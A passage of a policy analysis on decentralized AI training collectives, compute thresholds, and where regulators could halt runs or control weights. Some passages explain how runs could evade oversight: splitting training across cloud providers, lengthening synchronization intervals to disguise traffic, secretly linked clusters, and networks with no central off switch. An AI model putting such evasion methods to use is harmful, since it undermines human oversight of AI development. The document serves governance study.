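Bandwidth is probably not the main obstacle to 10^25. Epoch AI worked out how far INTELLECT-1's methods could stretch. Stronger compression would allow a model 8 times as large over the same connections. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so it could absorb 64 times the compute. Letting the machines train while their updates travel would allow another doubling in size, or 4 times the compute. Together these steps give:

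6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold and well below the US one. Covenant AI has already used stronger compression than Epoch AI assumed, so the technical limit may be higher.

However, Covenant AI's system would not work unchanged with hundreds of peers, because each peer downloads everyone else's updates. With 300 peers and a model of the same size, every peer would download about 600 gigabytes per round. At the 500 megabits per second that Covenant AI assumed, the download would take 2.7 hours, while each round has only 20 minutes of training. The organizers could combine updates in stages or synchronize less often, but they would need to show that the model still learned well. The validator would also have many more peers to check, so it could test each one less often.

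Model size creates another problem. Covenant-72B would have to train on about 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter would instead suggest a model with around 290 billion parameters. Training a model that size would take roughly 3,200 gigabytes of memory by Douillard and colleagues' figures, about twice what eight B200s hold. Splitting the model across peers avoids this limit but is harder to make reliable. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The company then spent months testing a model a tenth of that size.

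Those tests used more compute than the models the company has since announced. More than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model covered almost 15 trillion tokens in total, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A collective can therefore use a lot of compute without any single model crossing even the lowest threshold.

Lost efficiency wouldn't stop a collective from crossing a threshold, but it would give people less reason to try. Epoch AI's simple rule implies that 300 peers would need about three times the compute of a centralized run to train an equally good model. A model they trained with 10^25 FLOP would be about as good as one trained conventionally with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only a little more than Marin's compute budget. The rule probably overstates the loss for such a large model. Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventional model trained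 with similar compute at around the same time.

The organizations most able to pay for 10^25 FLOP have the least need for a collective, because they can rent all their GPUs in one place, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. Prime Intellect's $130 million funding round or Nous Research's $90 million round could cover the lower cost estimates several times over. A collective makes more sense if contributors donate their machines, investors in a token bear the cost, or the participants particularly want to avoid relying on one company.

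Collectives may also train much better models without getting closer to the thresholds. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. If collectives could use similar methods, a run the size of Covenant-72B might produce a model that would previously have required more than 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would still not presume that it posed a systemic risk.

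## Where a regulator could intervene in a collective's run

A collective that wants strangers' GPUs has to advertise, so its training runs are easy to find. Nous Research's website shows Psyche's live runs with real-time statistics, and Templar Research published updates while Covenant-72B was still training. A regulator would have more trouble finding someone who can carry out an order to stop a run or withhold a model.

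The table lists the main points where a regulator could intervene in the documented runs. It applies only if some law gives the regulator the power to act, which today's compute thresholds often would not. Several of the precedents are only analogies.

| Point of contact | What an order could achieve | What it could not do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding company | Stop a launch, software updates and the official release | Recover copies that contributors hold | US order to Anthropic, 2026 |
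| Coordinator or validator | Halt the run at once, if the peers depend on it | Prevent peers from finding a replacement | Bittensor's foundation halted its own network in 2024, without an order |
| Cloud storage | Interrupt the exchange of updates and identify account holders | Keep peers from changing provider | Ooki DAO judgment, which covered the website's hosts |
| Rented GPUs | Identify customers and cut off their machines | Reach GPUs that contributors own | US order on cloud providers, 2023, since revoked |
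| Site hosting the weights | Remove the main download page | Delete copies people already have | Ooki DAO judgment |
| Token exchanges | Make miners' rewards harder to sell | Stop donors or private trades | Tornado Cash sanctions, which a court later limited |
| Investors | Discourage further funding | Undo spending that has already happened | Lido lawsuit, which a private investor brought |

### The company behind the run

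The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could act through a developer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. The government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order's legal basis is hard to judge because the government had not made the text public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*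 came out.

The organizer of a permissionless run would find it very hard to obey a similar order without stopping the run. Every peer in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the model, and Covenant AI didn't need to know who the peers were or where they lived. It could have stopped issuing new settings and canceled the official release, but peers who ignored the order would still have had the model and the software. Pluralis could have complied more easily because it ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B itself.

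### Coordinators and shared storage

An order to whoever runs the coordinating machines could stop training within minutes. Pluralis's run would stop if it turned off its two end stages, and CrowdGPT's would stop if its developer turned off the central server. Covenant-72B also depended on its leading validator, but another validator with enough stake could probably have taken over.

An order to Nous Research would probably have ended the Consilience run on the Psyche network, because the company screened the machines and chose the data. Nous says coordinating Psyche through the Solana blockchain makes the network "censorship-resistant". This is plausible for the scheduling, since a regulator can't easily make a public blockchain drop one program.

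In Bittensor's storage system, the keys for reading each peer's updates are public, which makes contributions easy to track, as Lidin and colleagues point out. A regulator could use the same keys to count the active peers and follow the run without asking anyone's permission. Outsiders usually can't do this with a company's private run.

The regulator could order Cloudflare, which stored the updates, to close the peers' accounts and identify who opened them. Training would stall at the next exchange of updates. But the software works with any provider that supports the same widely used storage standard, so the peers could move their updates to a company in another country.

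### Rented GPUs

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as a monitoring tool that governments could use now. Software can also recognize AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. However, those tests didn't include attempts to hide training, and accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers, as a collective's usually is.

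The main American precedent was a 2023 executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025. It required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The reporting rule would not have covered Covenant-72B even if its roughly 195 active B200s had all been in one building, because their combined peak was about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1% of the reporting level.

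Identity checks could reach smaller customers. Ansari describes a proposal under which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when they reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. The fraction would have to be tiny to catch a collective's members, because a peer that took part in the whole Covenant-72B run did about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Providers would also have to pool their records to see that two dozen such customers were training the same model.

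### Exchanges and investors

Miners who rent GPUs need to turn their tokens into money. If a regulator ordered exchanges to stop trading TAO, many miners would probably leave, but the order would affect every Bittensor subnet, including those that have nothing to do with training. It would not affect runs like INTELLECT-1, whose contributors donated their machines.

Investors are usually easy to identify. Kryś and colleagues counted $145 million in funding for six startups in 2025, led by Nous Research with $50 million and Gensyn with $43 million. Pressure on investors works slowly because a company can keep spending what it has already raised. It may work best on companies that have other products to protect, as Nous and Prime Intellect now do.

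### Why open weights end most of these options

Once a collective publishes its weights, none of these orders can do much about the copies. At 16 bits per number, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A hosting site can delete its page, but anyone with a copy can upload it somewhere else. Anthropic was able to withdraw its models because its customers used them through a service and never had the weights.

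Even an unpublished model is hard to erase. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves more along the way. Nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Authorities might be able to stop weights held by a limited group from spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. In a permissionless run, that group includes everyone who has joined. Covenant-72B's weights were therefore partly out of Covenant AI's control from the first round, months before it published them.

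Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. But Kryś and colleagues argue that serving a model to many users still takes expensive hardware, usually in data centers, so governments keep some influence over large-scale use. That influence wouldn't help much against a single criminal with Covenant-72B, whose weights fit on two H100s. A regulator who wants to prevent any misuse has to act before training starts or very soon afterward.

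### What Kryś and colleagues recommend

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues identified three problems for governments: the spread of dangerous capabilities, models that are harder to shut down, and oversight that is easier to evade.

Decentralized training could let more people build advanced models. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging collectives by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what is already available. If their models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good enough defenses, governments may not need to intervene. By that standard the collectives have added little so far, since Covenant-72B was only about as good as a model Meta had released in 2023.

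Their concern about shutdown is the No-Off Problem that Long described, in which a model runs on a network with no central point to switch off. They were writing about a possible future design that none of the documented runs has reached.

Oversight becomes harder with compute structuring, in which a developer divides a large training run among several cloud companies so that no single company sees enough activity to report it. The companies might detect this if they shared and compared records of how much data their customers' machines send and to which addresses. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval further to disguise the pattern. Public collectives don't hide their runs this way, but they develop and publish methods that someone else could use in secret.

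Kryś and colleagues make several policy suggestions:

- Speed up work on customer identity checks, workload monitoring and controls built into chips.
- Estimate how much computing power people could pool from consumer GPUs and small data centers.
- Consider extending export controls to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of GPU memory.
- Fund research on making society more resilient to misuse.

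They would also keep existing export controls on chips, because low-communication training changes how developers can use GPUs without reducing the number they need. Controls on networking inside servers could hinder peers like Covenant-72B's, which each split the model across eight GPUs, but would do little about Pluralis-8B, whose contributors could take part with one gaming card. Built-in chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips, according to one estimate that Ansari cites.

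### A treaty that would cover today's collectives

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

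The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have a lower limit of 10^23. Four of the five collective runs in the table would need approval, and Marin's conventional run would be banned:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The 128-machine run on IOTA | 9 × 10^20 (planned) | Below the monitored range |
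| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) | Banned |

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Two of those four would start regulating training at 10^25 FLOP and ban it at 10^27, and another would ban it at 10^25. Covenant-72B's total compute would be below all of these limits.

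The draft treaty also requires each country to register any group of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, and to keep it in a monitored facility. One Covenant-72B peer would exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A B200 manages roughly 2,250 trillion, half its 8-bit speed, so a peer with eight of them has:

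8 × 2,250 ÷ 989 ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents

Its memory, roughly 1,500 gigabytes, is also over the limit of 1,280. An INTELLECT-1 node with eight H100s would be under both limits on its own. But chips also count as one cluster if their owners connect them "to perform workloads together", so INTELLECT-1's 112 GPUs would need registration as a group. Even Pluralis-8B would be covered, because its 60 or so simultaneous contributors each had at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, which adds up to roughly 1,440.

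These rules would probably end open collectives, even though their runs fall within the treaty's permitted range. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing. The organizer would have to hand over all the code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. Covenant-72B had no single facility to inspect, and Pluralis-8B's contributors would have had to move their machines to a declared site. A company like Prime Intellect could comply by training in one data center, where it would no longer need a collective.

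The treaty would be harder to enforce against collectives that hid. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If 100 groups secretly connected clusters of that size, they could reach that total in about a week, or somewhat longer with lost efficiency. At 2025 prices, all 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million.

Barnett suggests several responses, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower limit on their size, and searches by intelligence agencies. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, although a competent group might disguise it. Covenant-72B's traffic suggests that detection would be hard. A peer uploaded 2 gigabytes about every 21 minutes, an average of 13 megabits per second. Its downloads of updates from 19 other peers averaged about 240 megabits per second, which would stand out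 on a home connection but not in a data center.

### Whether governments should want this control

Jake Brukhman, the founder of the investment firm CoinFund, sees decentralized AI as a defense against concentrated power. In *For the U.S. to maintain tech supremacy, it must embrace decentralization* (2025), he accused American politicians of promising to challenge Big Tech while shutting out the developers best placed to compete with it. He later cited Anthropic's compliance with the export order as evidence that governments were tightening their control over AI, according to Live Bitcoin News. The ability to make a model unavailable everywhere with one letter to one company is useful to a regulator, but Brukhman sees it as the danger.

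Brukhman also has money at stake. CoinFund has backed Prime Intellect and Gensyn, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as one of the investors in Pluralis. His argument about power doesn't depend on collectives catching up with the largest companies, but some of his claims do. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralized networks as a third competitor that is gaining ground faster than the United States or China. The compute figures don't support this, since no known collective run has used more compute than Covenant-72B.

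Other supporters make a more modest case. In an October 2026 report based partly on 36 interviews, the Decentralization Research Center acknowledges that frontier-scale training is still concentrated but argues that alternatives can be useful without matching that scale. Kryś and colleagues add that collectives could train on private data without moving it to a central company, which might produce models better suited to local needs.

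Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that collectives want to challenge, takes the political argument seriously. He writes that distributed training could shift power from a few companies with huge amounts of compute to a "larger federated collective", but only if distributed training catches up. He contrasts the roughly 160 chips used to train Covenant-72B with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for frontier models. He can imagine collectives supplying many of the models that run on personal devices while companies keep the most powerful ones in the cloud.

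Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, see little reason for governments to worry yet. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train frontier models. Governments can watch those companies' chip purchases even if the companies spread the chips across many sites, and cloud providers can share information about large customers. This is a good argument about frontier training, but it applies less to a collective whose members each rent eight GPUs. According to the article, reinforcement learning could also make training easier to spread out and harder to track.

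Epoch AI is less reassuring about models behind the frontier. It concludes that decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can effectively control, at least if enforcement depends on large data centers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents one such system, makes a similar point approvingly. It says that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly", where the bottleneck is the scarce computing power on which regulation relies.

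These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sizes of model. The main disagreement is over whether a model becomes dangerous when it gets close to the frontier or when it reaches a fixed level of ability. If defenders always have much better models, a collective that stays years behind may pose little extra risk. But some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, could remain dangerous however far the frontier moves. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, in nine months to three years, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10^25 FLOP to train.
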